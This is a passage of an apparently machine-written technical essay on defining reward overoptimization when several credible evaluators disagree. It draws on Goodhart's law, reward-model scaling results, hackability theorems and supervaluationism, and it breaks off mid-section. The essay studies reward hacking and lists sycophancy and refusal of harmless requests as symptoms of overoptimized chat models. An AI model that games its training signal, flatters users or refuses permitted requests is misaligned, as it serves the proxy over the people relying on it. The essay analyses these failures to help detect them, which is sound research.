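# Defining Overoptimization When Several Credible Evaluators Disagree

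## Proxies, references and why there can be several references

Overoptimization is a failure in machine learning in which a system's score on the measure used to train it keeps rising while the quality that measure was supposed to stand for gets worse. The idea is older than machine learning. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists the familiar symptoms in chat models: stock phrases, hedging, flattery of the user, constant apology and refusals of harmless requests.

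Researchers usually establish overoptimization by comparing the training score with one score that they trust more. If the training score rises and the trusted score falls, the system has overoptimized. This test is clear when there is only one trusted score. Suppose instead that three evaluators deserve equal trust, and the score from one falls while the scores from the other two rise. Whether the system has overoptimized then depends on whether the definition requires a fall in any one of the three scores, a majority of them, or all of them.

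The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses for each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions and collect people's choices between pairs of responses. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, then adjust the policy so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. The *proxy* is the score that training optimizes, which can come from a reward model or from another language model that grades responses against a written list of criteria. People check the proxy's gains against a *reference*, an evaluator that they trust more than the proxy and do not use in training. Developers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, during training. Grading every checkpoint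 with both the proxy and the reference gives two curves.

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes responses towards high proxy scores. It increases with more training steps or with a larger n in best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers often track its effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, which is zero when the two behave identically and grows as the current policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely gave.

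Overoptimization is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy score, even on new prompts. The problem is that the proxy score doesn't quite measure the intended goal.

### The single-reference picture

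The standard setup comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before real quality suffered. Paying people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called it the "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy had an average score of zero.

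The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and the amount of preference data used to train it. Roughly, α captures how much gold reward rises per unit of distance at the start, and β captures how quickly that gain turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

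The same pattern appears in much newer systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with one language model as the training judge and a stronger model from a different family as the gold judge. The gold judge cost about twenty times as much, so they used it only for checks every 20 training steps. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among responses, including best-of-n.

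Current definitions keep the form of the 2022 experiment. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, defines overoptimization as a decline in a gold or held-out metric as optimization of the proxy continues. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the term only for measurable degradation under a stronger evaluation signal. The word "held-out" bases the reference's authority on its separation from training, while "stronger" bases it on competence. Both definitions mention only one reference, so neither covers two held-out metrics, or the scores of two equally strong judges, that move in opposite directions.

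### What "falls" leaves open

Even with one reference, "the reference falls" is incomplete until we specify a *baseline*, the earlier score we compare against, and a *threshold*, the smallest drop that counts as a fall. In this literature, the baseline is usually either the starting policy's score or the highest score of any earlier checkpoint.

The gold curves show how much it matters whether overoptimization is measured from the peak or from the starting policy. The distances at which the gold score peaks and returns to its starting level of zero can be derived from the two fitted formulas, though the experiment did not measure them directly. For best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.72 times as far. Between these two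 points, the policy is worse than it was at the peak but still better than it was at the start, so every policy there is overoptimized if measured from the peak and none is if measured from the starting policy. Because KL divergence is the square of d, the return to zero comes at four times the peak's divergence for best-of-n sampling and more than seven times for reinforcement learning.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a critical point beyond which further optimization lowers true performance, which implies that the reference is the peak. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the start as the reference. Its definition is the most explicit one available, and it has two parts.

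Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a *base policy*, meaning some ordinary way of behaving before optimization begins. They point out that training on the exact negative of the true reward would drive the true reward down, but nobody would call that reward hacking (their name for the failure), because the negative was never a reasonable stand-in. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes there because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under normal human driving.

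The remaining part fixes baseline and threshold at one stroke. Write J(π, R) for the average reward R that policy π earns over time, with later rewards discounted. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for the proxy, satisfies

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The base policy is the baseline and the threshold is zero, so any drop in true reward below the base policy's counts as hacking. In the traffic simulation, the optimized cars block the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic speeds up, but the cars on the ramps stand still, and commutes become far longer than under human driving. In the RLHF experiment, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimizing the proxy without restraint lowered this to 9.16, which is hacking. Training with the usual KL penalty ended at 16.81, above the baseline, so it isn't hacking. The definition is practical because a developer left worse off by optimization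 might as well have used the base policy.

The peak baseline is the stricter of the two. A policy that scores below its start also scores below its peak, because the peak is at least as high as the start, but a policy can fall below its peak and still score above its start. A developer deciding when to stop training will care about the peak, and one checking whether training helped will care about the start. With noisy scores, the peak baseline also needs a threshold above zero, because the highest of many readings is likely to be partly luck, and the next reading will tend to be lower even if the policy has not become worse. Below, *decline* means a fall in a reference's score relative to a stated baseline while the proxy's score rises.

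### Why there may be no single reference

The researchers who built these experiments cast doubt on the reference itself. Gao and colleagues note that their setting captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. The labels can also differ from what people actually want, for reasons that range from the mundane (labellers choose a response that only appears to match their intent) to questions that philosophers have not settled. Laidlaw and colleagues had a related problem, because the "true" reward in their RLHF experiment was just a larger reward model. In the other environments, they trained a policy directly on the true reward to see the best attainable result. They left this run out for RLHF because a policy under enough optimization pressure could hack the "true" reward as well.

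Whether an evaluator is a reference thus depends on its role in a given experiment. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split one preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized the policy against one model and kept the other for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Both models had an equal chance to learn human preferences, and swapping the halves would have swapped the proxy and the reference.

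Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a general argument from this difficulty. The usual account of Goodhart's law compares a proxy, U, with a set of true values, V. Steiner calls this Absolute Goodhart and holds that people have no such V. To infer what a person wants, an observer has to decide what counts as the person, which surroundings to consider, how to infer preferences from behaviour, what to do when the preferences conflict, and how to extend them to situations the person has never met. Reasonable observers can make these choices differently and arrive at different values. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner adds that even complete knowledge of a person's brain state might allow more than one account of what that person wants.

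His replacement is Relative Goodhart, in which one inferred set of values can be compared only with other inferred sets. The familiar arguments still apply, but they now show that optimization makes several reasonable accounts of what people want diverge from one another, rather than making a proxy diverge from the true values. The accounts agree about everyday situations but differ about strange ones, which optimization tends to lead to. On easy problems, nobody would notice a difference between the two pictures. For example, when a program that plays a boat-racing game drives in circles to collect bonus points and never finishes the race, the verdict is the same under every sensible account of what its designers wanted.

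Steiner's argument is about AI systems that would learn human values, but it also applies to judges that grade chat responses, which he does not mention. A judge's list of criteria reflects one set of choices about what people want from a response, and someone else could have chosen differently.

One reader raised a good objection in the comments, arguing that Goodhart's law never needed true values because it works as an impossibility result. Someone proving that a thing is impossible can grant the other side favourable assumptions. If optimizing a proxy is dangerous even when true values exist and the proxy comes close to them, it is at least as dangerous without them. Steiner answered that he was criticizing the habit of assuming that people have a utility function inside them and then scoring an AI system against it. He said the hard question was how to talk about misalignment without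 such a unique standard.

Both have a point, but about different uses of Goodhart's law. An assumed V is enough when the law serves as a warning against trusting proxies, as the reader argued. Testing a particular training run, however, requires an actual score in place of V. If three candidate scores disagree, the impossibility result doesn't help us choose among them. The single-reference definition gives a separate verdict for each score and no way to combine the three.

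### Error, or a different standard

The same reader also asked Steiner whether his list of difficulties shows that no correct account of a person's values exists, or only that the correct account is hard to find. Evaluators can disagree for either reason, and the consequences depend on which it is.

The post *Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates the distinction with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched for it, but a thorough enough search would settle the question. The second is who properly won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee let the goal stand. All the relevant facts about the match are already known. The answer depends on whether "won" means the official result or a result within the rules, and further investigation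 cannot decide which meaning to use.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the distinction a statistical form. They treat a human label as a measurement. If there is one truth for everybody, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the item's true label, β_j an error that comes from the item (an ambiguous sentence, say), ρ_i a steady tendency of the annotator, and σ_ijt the accidents of the occasion, such as tiredness. They also extend the model to tasks on which several readings are valid, and there the true label itself may vary from one annotator to the next. Toxicity and hate speech are the usual examples.

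*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) suggests that much of the disagreement over chat responses is of the second sort. It cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Large public preference datasets nevertheless tend to use one annotator per example or merge several annotators' judgments into a single consensus label. A reward model trained on such data will therefore seem to reflect a single standard, whether or not the annotators shared one.

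The measurement model also helps to show which errors matter for overoptimization. What follows is a short derivation and not a published result. Let the average score of reference i at checkpoint c be

R_i(c) = m(c) + ρ_i + e_i(c).

Here m(c) is quality by a standard that all the references share, ρ_i is the reference's constant leniency or severity, and e_i(c) is an error that depends on what the checkpoint writes. The change since the starting checkpoint c0 is then

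R_i(c) − R_i(c0) = [m(c) − m(c0)] + [e_i(c) − e_i(c0)].

The constant ρ_i has dropped out, so a harsh judge and a lenient judge with the same standard will agree about whether a policy has declined, provided their other errors stay constant. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they treat the divergence of their two curves as a sign of hacking but do not interpret the size of the gap, because a fixed bias shifts a curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that the argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes, so they also examined the policy's outputs. They found template-like answers, and late in training every response to the science questions reached the length limit.

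Two references can therefore disagree about whether there is a decline only because their errors shift with the policy's output, or because they apply different standards, so that m becomes m_i. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence other than the scores, because any set of curves that fits one standard with shifting errors fits several standards with no errors equally well.

One way to separate errors from real variation is to look at the reasons behind the labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators label pairs of English sentences and explain each label, then judge in a second round whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label without a valid reason counts as an error, while different labels with valid reasons count as real variation. Another way is to check whether the disagreement can be fixed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model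 Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes in running the task. Finding the mistake or improving the method generally removes this noise. The same remedies will not remove disagreement that comes from the beliefs and experience the task calls on.

When references disagree because of error, it makes sense to keep measuring. More measurement only makes a disagreement over standards clearer, so somebody has to decide what to do about it. Most real disagreements probably involve both error and different standards.

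### What makes a reference admissible

Not every evaluator belongs in the comparison, so a definition that counts references first needs a rule for which ones to include. The *admissible set* is the set of credible references among which there is no agreed reason to prefer one. A reference must meet three conditions to belong to it.

A reference has to be competent on cases with checkable, undisputed answers, such as whether a sum is correct, whether a quotation appears in the source, or whether a medical claim is true when the truth is known. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Such an evaluator's dissent on medical answers should not count, because it does not reflect a rival standard of medical accuracy. But an evaluator that is competent on ordinary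 responses may not be competent on heavily optimized ones. In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxies also agreed well enough with the true reward under the base policy, but this agreement broke down under optimization. The checkable cases should therefore include output from late checkpoints.

A reference also has to be independent of the proxy, which takes more than keeping it out of training. If an evaluator shares the proxy's weaknesses, its score can rise with the proxy's for the same bad reason and hide a decline. This is presumably why Yang and colleagues took their gold judge from another model family. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) collects findings that reward models that share pretraining (the long initial training on general text) make correlated errors, and that reward models trained on the same preference data can still disagree because they carry over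 different values from pretraining. Shared pretraining is therefore a reason to doubt a reference's independence. Splitting a dataset in half, as in Lambert's example, gives a reference that was kept out of training but still reflects the same labellers' habits. References should also be independent of each other, since two near-copies of one model provide little more information than one and should not be counted as two.

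Finally, there must be no agreed ground for preferring another reference. If everyone involved accepts that a specialist grades drug dosages better than a layman, the specialist is the reference on dosages and the single-reference definition works as before. Often nobody can point to such a ground. One evaluator may value completeness more and another brevity, or one may prefer caution and another directness, each with sound reasons and a clean record on checkable cases. The set of admissible references then has several members, and a *split case* becomes possible, in which a model has declined by some of them but not by others.

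This last condition is the most open to abuse. A developer who dislikes a verdict can find a reason to prefer a more favourable reference, or claim that an unfavourable one never had equal standing. Choosing the admissible set still requires judgement, but fixing it before training starts prevents anyone from making that judgement after seeing the results.

### A running example

Suppose a policy has a starting checkpoint, c0, and three later ones, c1 to c3. The proxy score rises from each checkpoint to the next. Three admissible references, R1, R2 and R3, score each checkpoint on a common scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented and chosen to make the disagreement neat.

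| | c0 | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | start | higher | higher | highest |
| R1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| R3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Below their c0 score | none | R1 | R1, R2 | R1, R2, R3 |
| Any-reference definition | no | failure | failure | failure |
| Majority definition | no | no | failure | failure |
| All-references definition | no | no | no | failure |

The *any-reference definition* counts a policy as overoptimized if its score declines on at least one admissible reference. The *majority definition* requires a decline on more than half of them, and the *all-references definition* requires a decline on every one, which resembles supervaluationism in the philosophy of vagueness. Suppose we apply all three to the same training run and scores, with c0 as the baseline, and count any fall as a decline. Overoptimization then begins at c1 on the any-reference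 definition, because R1 drops from 4 to 1. It begins at c2 on the majority definition, when R2 drops from 3 to 1, and at c3 on the all-references definition, when R3 drops from 2 to 1. Checkpoints c1 and c2 are split cases.

Each reference uses each number from 1 to 4 exactly once, so its row ranks the four checkpoints from worst to best. The verdicts depend only on whether each reference places a checkpoint above or below its own baseline, so a 3 from R1 never has to be compared with a 3 from R2. The result for c1 also shows how little a developer can learn from a single reference, because one with only R1 would have seen a collapse there and one with only R2 or R3 an improvement.

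Measuring from each reference's own earlier peak doesn't change the dates in this table, because R1 peaks at c0, R2 at c1 and R3 at c2, and each is below its peak from the next checkpoint on. The threshold matters more. If a fall must be at least two points to count, R1 still shows decline from c0 at c1, and R1 and R2 both do at c2. At c3, all three references are only one point below their starting scores, so none shows decline and c3 is not a failure under any definition, even though it is the only checkpoint that scores below the start on every reference. If falls are measured from the earlier peaks with the same threshold, R2 and R3 show decline at c3 and R1 does not, so c3 is a failure under the majority definition and a split case.

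## Failure as decline by any one reference

The any-reference definition lets a single falling score decide the verdict. To state it exactly, let A be the admissible set, π0 the baseline policy, and t ≥ 0 the smallest drop that counts as a fall. J_P(π) is the average score that policy π gets from the proxy, and J_i(π) is its average score from reference i. Reference i shows decline at π if

J_P(π) > J_P(π0) and J_i(π) < J_i(π0) − t.

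The policy is overoptimized if this holds for at least one reference i in A. Gains on the other references make no difference, however large they are.

Adding a reference to A can therefore turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse, because any reference that declined before is still in the set. In the running example, overoptimization begins at c3 if R3 is the only reference, at c2 if R2 is added, and at c1 if R1 is added as well. A count of failures thus means little without the number of references used. A developer who wants to pass also has a reason to admit as few references as possible.

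### Whether one decline is enough

The definition counts a decline on any one admissible reference as failure because that reference may detect a harm that the others miss. If there were an agreed reason to discount the reference, it would not be admissible.

An extra reference is more likely to catch something new the more it differs from the rest. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models acting as judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of how to combine such judges, reports a typical correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 between them. A panel like this can unanimously approve a harmful change because every member misses the harm for the same reason.

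The overlap is only partial, though. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. Their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. References that apply different standards can overlap even less, since one may count a missing caveat as a harm while another counts it as good editing. The claim that each reference may detect something the others miss is therefore more secure when the references apply different standards than when they are similar models with the same instructions.

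The claim that nobody may discount the reference is true by the definition of admissibility, but it applies equally to every reference. At c1 in the running example, R1 falls from 4 to 1 while R2 and R3 each rise by a point. Since nobody may discount any of the three, the argument needs a further reason why R1's fall should outweigh the two rises.

One possible reason is that judges accept bad work more often than they reject good work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 language models' verdicts with those of human experts on feedback for 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If we take the rates to be 96% and 25%, a rejection is much stronger evidence than an acceptance, because a judge is about six times as likely to reject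 a bad item as a good one (25% against 4%) but only about 1.3 times as likely to accept a good item as a bad one (96% against 75%).

A single rejection is still not conclusive. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a single rejection means roughly a one-in-three chance that the item is bad. The best voting rule that Jain and colleagues found marked an item invalid when at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points, against 4.8 for a simple majority. They needed human-labelled examples to find this threshold, and therefore an agreed right answer. When admissible references apply different standards, there is no such answer to calibrate against.

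A fall in a reference's average score is stronger evidence than a single rejection because accidental errors partly cancel over many responses, though systematic quirks do not. The evidence on judges therefore supports a modest version of the argument, that a decline on one admissible reference is enough reason to withhold a verdict of no overoptimization and examine the outputs. Calling that decline a failure requires the value judgement that gains by other standards cannot make up for the loss. That judgement is plausible for dangerous medical advice but much less plausible for style.

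### Which proxies are safe against one reference

The definition tests a finished run. Before training, a developer would like to know whether optimizing a given proxy could lower a reference at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answered this for a single reference. They call a proxy P and a reference R *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

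J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the reference. If no such pair of policies exists, P and R are *unhackable*. This happens in two uninteresting cases. A score is *trivial* if it is the same for every policy in the set, which leaves nothing to optimize. Two scores are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order, which makes the proxy as good as the reference. The useful question is whether any other unhackable pairs of scores exist.

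Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen.

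That second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it uncleaned. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward. If it stops cleaning the kitchen so that it can clean the attic every time, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

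The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that randomized policies have this effect in general. If a policy set contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the policy set are equivalent on it. Containing an open set means, roughly, including some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It requires finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, no unreachable states, and rewards that depend only on the current step, but it assumes nothing else about where actions lead.

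Leaving out implausible policies doesn't help, because the policies that come within a fixed margin of the best achievable score contain an open set, and so do the nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a study of agents that plan with inaccurate simulations, later proved the same theorem in a different way.

The result is so strong because average scores are linear in *visit counts*. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Its average score is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. If we treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each non-trivial reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction score higher. When two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the score under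 one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies contains small steps in every direction, so it contains one like this. Two non-trivial rewards rule out such a step only if they have the same direction, and because the slope of a linear function is the same everywhere, they then rank all policies in the same order.

A made-up example with one prompt and three possible responses shows how little disagreement is needed.

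| Response | Proxy | Reference U | Reference V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial answer | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and both references rank the three responses in the same order. One policy always gives the partial answer, and another gives the full answer 55% of the time and otherwise refuses. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy from 5 to 5.5 and lowers U from 6 to 5.5. The proxy and U are hackable because they assign different values to a partial answer, and those values determine which mixtures of responses score higher.

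Language models fit this setting if we treat the text so far as the state and the next word or word fragment as the action. However, a model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can reach almost certainly contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite policy sets of this kind allow interesting unhackable pairs and others do not. A local version of the argument still works for parameters, though this is an inference from the geometry and not part of their theorem. If the direction of parameter change that raises the proxy fastest differs from the one that raises the reference fastest, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the reference. Two separately built evaluators would almost never share exactly the same direction across billions of parameters.

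### Two references that disagree

With one reference, a safe proxy exists at least in principle, because a rescaled copy of the reference is safe. But if the policy set contains an open set and two non-trivial references order its policies differently, every non-trivial proxy is hackable against at least one of them.

This corollary follows from the theorem but is not itself a published result. If a proxy were unhackable against both references, the theorem would make it equivalent to each of them. Both references would then order the policies as the proxy does, so they would agree with each other, which contradicts the assumption.

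The proxy in the table is also hackable against V. A policy that gives the full answer 45% of the time and otherwise refuses scores 4.5 on both the proxy and V. Always giving the partial answer instead raises the proxy score to 5 and lowers the V score to 4. The proxy is the mean of U and V, so averaging the references produced a score that is hackable against both.

The corollary might seem to depend on having infinitely many policies, because Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set of policies, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The saved checkpoints of a training run are a finite set, so this result gives some hope when there is only one reference.

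With several references, unhackability can be just as restrictive on a finite set of policies. If one reference prefers π to π′ and another prefers π′ to π, a proxy that is unhackable against both must score the two policies equally, since a preference either way would contradict one of the references. In the running example, R1 and R2 disagree about how c1 compares with each of c0, c2 and c3. A proxy that is unhackable against all three references must therefore give all four checkpoints the same score, which leaves nothing to optimize.

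Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability does not guarantee hacking, because the definition covers every pair of policies, including pairs that would never arise in training. They propose that later work weight each case by how likely an optimizer is to encounter it. When Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on randomly generated proxies in small simulated environments, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, although the theorem implies that almost every such pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable.

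### Comparing only with the starting policy

A claim of overoptimization is about one run. The any-reference definition compares the trained policy with a baseline, and if the baseline is the starting policy, only one pair of policies matters. If the definition instead required a proxy to be safe across all pairs, every non-trivial proxy would fail by the corollary, and the definition would be useless.

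*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) restricts hackability in this way. Its method trains a policy on a reward function written by a person. People then compare that policy's behaviour with that of an older policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. (The paper calls the older policy the reference policy, but here it is a baseline and does not evaluate anything.) The method uses these comparisons to train a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the original reward overrated, and then repeats the cycle.

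They prove that once a further round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy does at least as well as the older one by the true reward. The repaired reward and the true reward are then unhackable relative to the set of those two policies. The proof needs strong assumptions. People's preferences must be error-free and reflect how far each course of action falls short of the best possible one. People must compare every possible course of action under one policy with every possible one under the other. The repaired reward must fit all their answers, and the trained policy must be optimal for that reward.

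The guarantee covers only that pair of policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. Results eventually got worse in a simulated insulin-dosing task but held steady or improved in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy.

The proof deals with one true reward. With several references, and counting any fall as a decline, the corresponding requirement is

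J_i(π) ≥ J_i(π0) for every reference i in A.

The starting policy always meets this requirement because its score cannot be lower than itself, so at least one policy passes however much the references disagree. The restriction therefore avoids the corollary, which compares all pairs and leaves no useful proxy.

The restriction lets a policy pass even after losing most of an earlier gain. Measuring decline from each reference's earlier peak would detect the loss, but it would compare each checkpoint with all the earlier ones, bringing back some of the pairs that the restriction removed. The guarantee that the starting policy passes is also weak, since a test that only the untrained policy can pass would rule out training.

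### The veto objection

The main objection to the any-reference definition is that one eccentric evaluator can block every improvement. Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar case. They assume that the true reward is unknown but lies within some angle θ of the proxy, where a larger angle means that two rewards order policies more differently. Every reward within that angle is then a possible reference, and their rule stops training before any of them can decline.

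The rule prevented a decline in every test, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They explain that continuing past the stopping point would almost surely lower exactly one of the possible rewards while raising most of the others. The rule stops anyway because of that one reward. Their family of rewards is also very broad, since closeness to the proxy is the only requirement, and it includes many rewards that nobody would defend.

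An obvious reply is to be stricter about which references count, which deals with faulty evaluators. *RoPoLL* reports that one small judge failed to produce a readable verdict on 33% of the multilingual samples in one dataset. If the software records such failures as zeros, a policy that triggers more of them will seem to have declined. The methods in *RoPoLL* are meant for panels in which fewer than half the judges are corrupted, but a single corrupted judge can make the any-reference definition give a false verdict. A consistently harsh evaluator does no damage, because its severity cancels out when its scores are compared with each other.

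Strict admission would also exclude the most eccentric evaluator, one that gives every response the negative of its proxy score. Its score would fall whenever the proxy score rose. If the proxy is reasonably accurate on ordinary responses, this evaluator will usually rank wrong answers above right ones and fail the checks on undisputed cases.

However, screening evaluators one at a time cannot rule out a complete veto. Suppose the starting policy gives every action some probability and any fall in a reference counts as a decline. We can then derive a condition from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. A small change of policy can raise the proxy without lowering any reference, unless some weighted sum of the references, with nonnegative weights, equals the negative of the proxy plus a constant. In that case, raising the proxy lowers the weighted sum, so at least one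 reference must fall.

Reasonable references can meet this condition together. Suppose a proxy rewards longer responses and warmer ones equally, while one reference favors brevity and another favors reserve. With only the first reference, training could still raise the proxy without lowering the reference score by making responses warmer, and with only the second, by making them longer. With both, every policy that raises the proxy lowers the score from at least one reference. The proxy is a poor choice for people who hold those two standards, so a complete veto may be a sign that the proxy needs changing.

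Another reply is to ignore small falls. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true reward changes by more than some amount ε. Suppose the proxy and a reference score responses on a common scale and never differ by more than δ on any response. Their average scores then differ by at most δ too, so the reference can't fall by more than 2δ when the proxy rises. In the table of three responses, the proxy is always within one point of U and V, so with a threshold of two points it is safe against both, even though they disagree. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a related guarantee for agents that plan in a simulation. If only reversals larger than ε count, none can occur within some planning horizon, which gets longer as ε grows or the simulation improves.

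Heavy optimization tends to produce the responses on which evaluators differ most, so a threshold δ measured on ordinary output may be far too small there. A threshold also ignores small declines that every reference shares. In the running example, a threshold of two points ignored such a decline at c3.

Weighting by severity multiplies the fall d_i on each reference by a weight w_i that reflects how serious the harm is, and counts it as failure if w_i × d_i exceeds a limit L for any reference. This is the same as giving each reference its own threshold, L/w_i. A small fall on a reference for drug safety can then count as failure while a small fall on one for style does not.

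The weights need a justification that doesn't treat one reference as more credible than another. Drug safety can have a higher weight than style because the harm is worse, and people who trust both evaluators equally can agree on that. This justification isn't available when two references grade the same quality by different standards. The weights also have to apply only to declines. If a gain on one reference can offset a decline on another, a single decline is no longer enough to count as failure, and the definition becomes a combined score.

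## Failure as decline by every reference

Under the all-references definition, a single reference that holds steady is enough to prevent a verdict of failure. In the notation introduced for the any-reference definition, a policy π is overoptimized if

J_P(π) > J_P(π0) and J_i(π) < J_i(π0) − t for every reference i in A.

In the running example, this holds only at c3. The definition looks generous to developers, who need just one favourable reference to avoid the label "overoptimized". The best argument for it comes from the philosophy of vagueness, which deals with sentences that are true on some acceptable readings of a word and false on others.

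### Truth on every acceptable reading

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A man of 1.90 metres is tall and a man of 1.65 metres is not, but in *Heaps and Gluts*, Odrowąż-Sypniewska (1999) points out that even an exact measurement does not settle whether a man of 1.75 metres is tall. Someone could settle it by drawing a line at, say, 1.72 or 1.78 metres. Each such line is a *precisification* of "tall", and it is admissible if it gets the clear cases right.

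The philosopher Kit Fine built a theory of truth on this idea. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), he proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this view *supervaluationism*, and they call truth on every admissible way of making a sentence precise *supertruth*. Rosanna Keefe defended the view at length in a book published in 2000.

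Fine's main argument concerns sentences with several vague parts. Take a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no precisification (way of making the words precise) makes the blob both. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, because some precisifications make it both and others don't. If a sentence's value depended only on whether its parts were true, false or indefinite, these two sentences would have the same value, since each joins two indefinite parts with "and". Supervaluationists can distinguish them because they evaluate the whole sentence on one precisification at a time.

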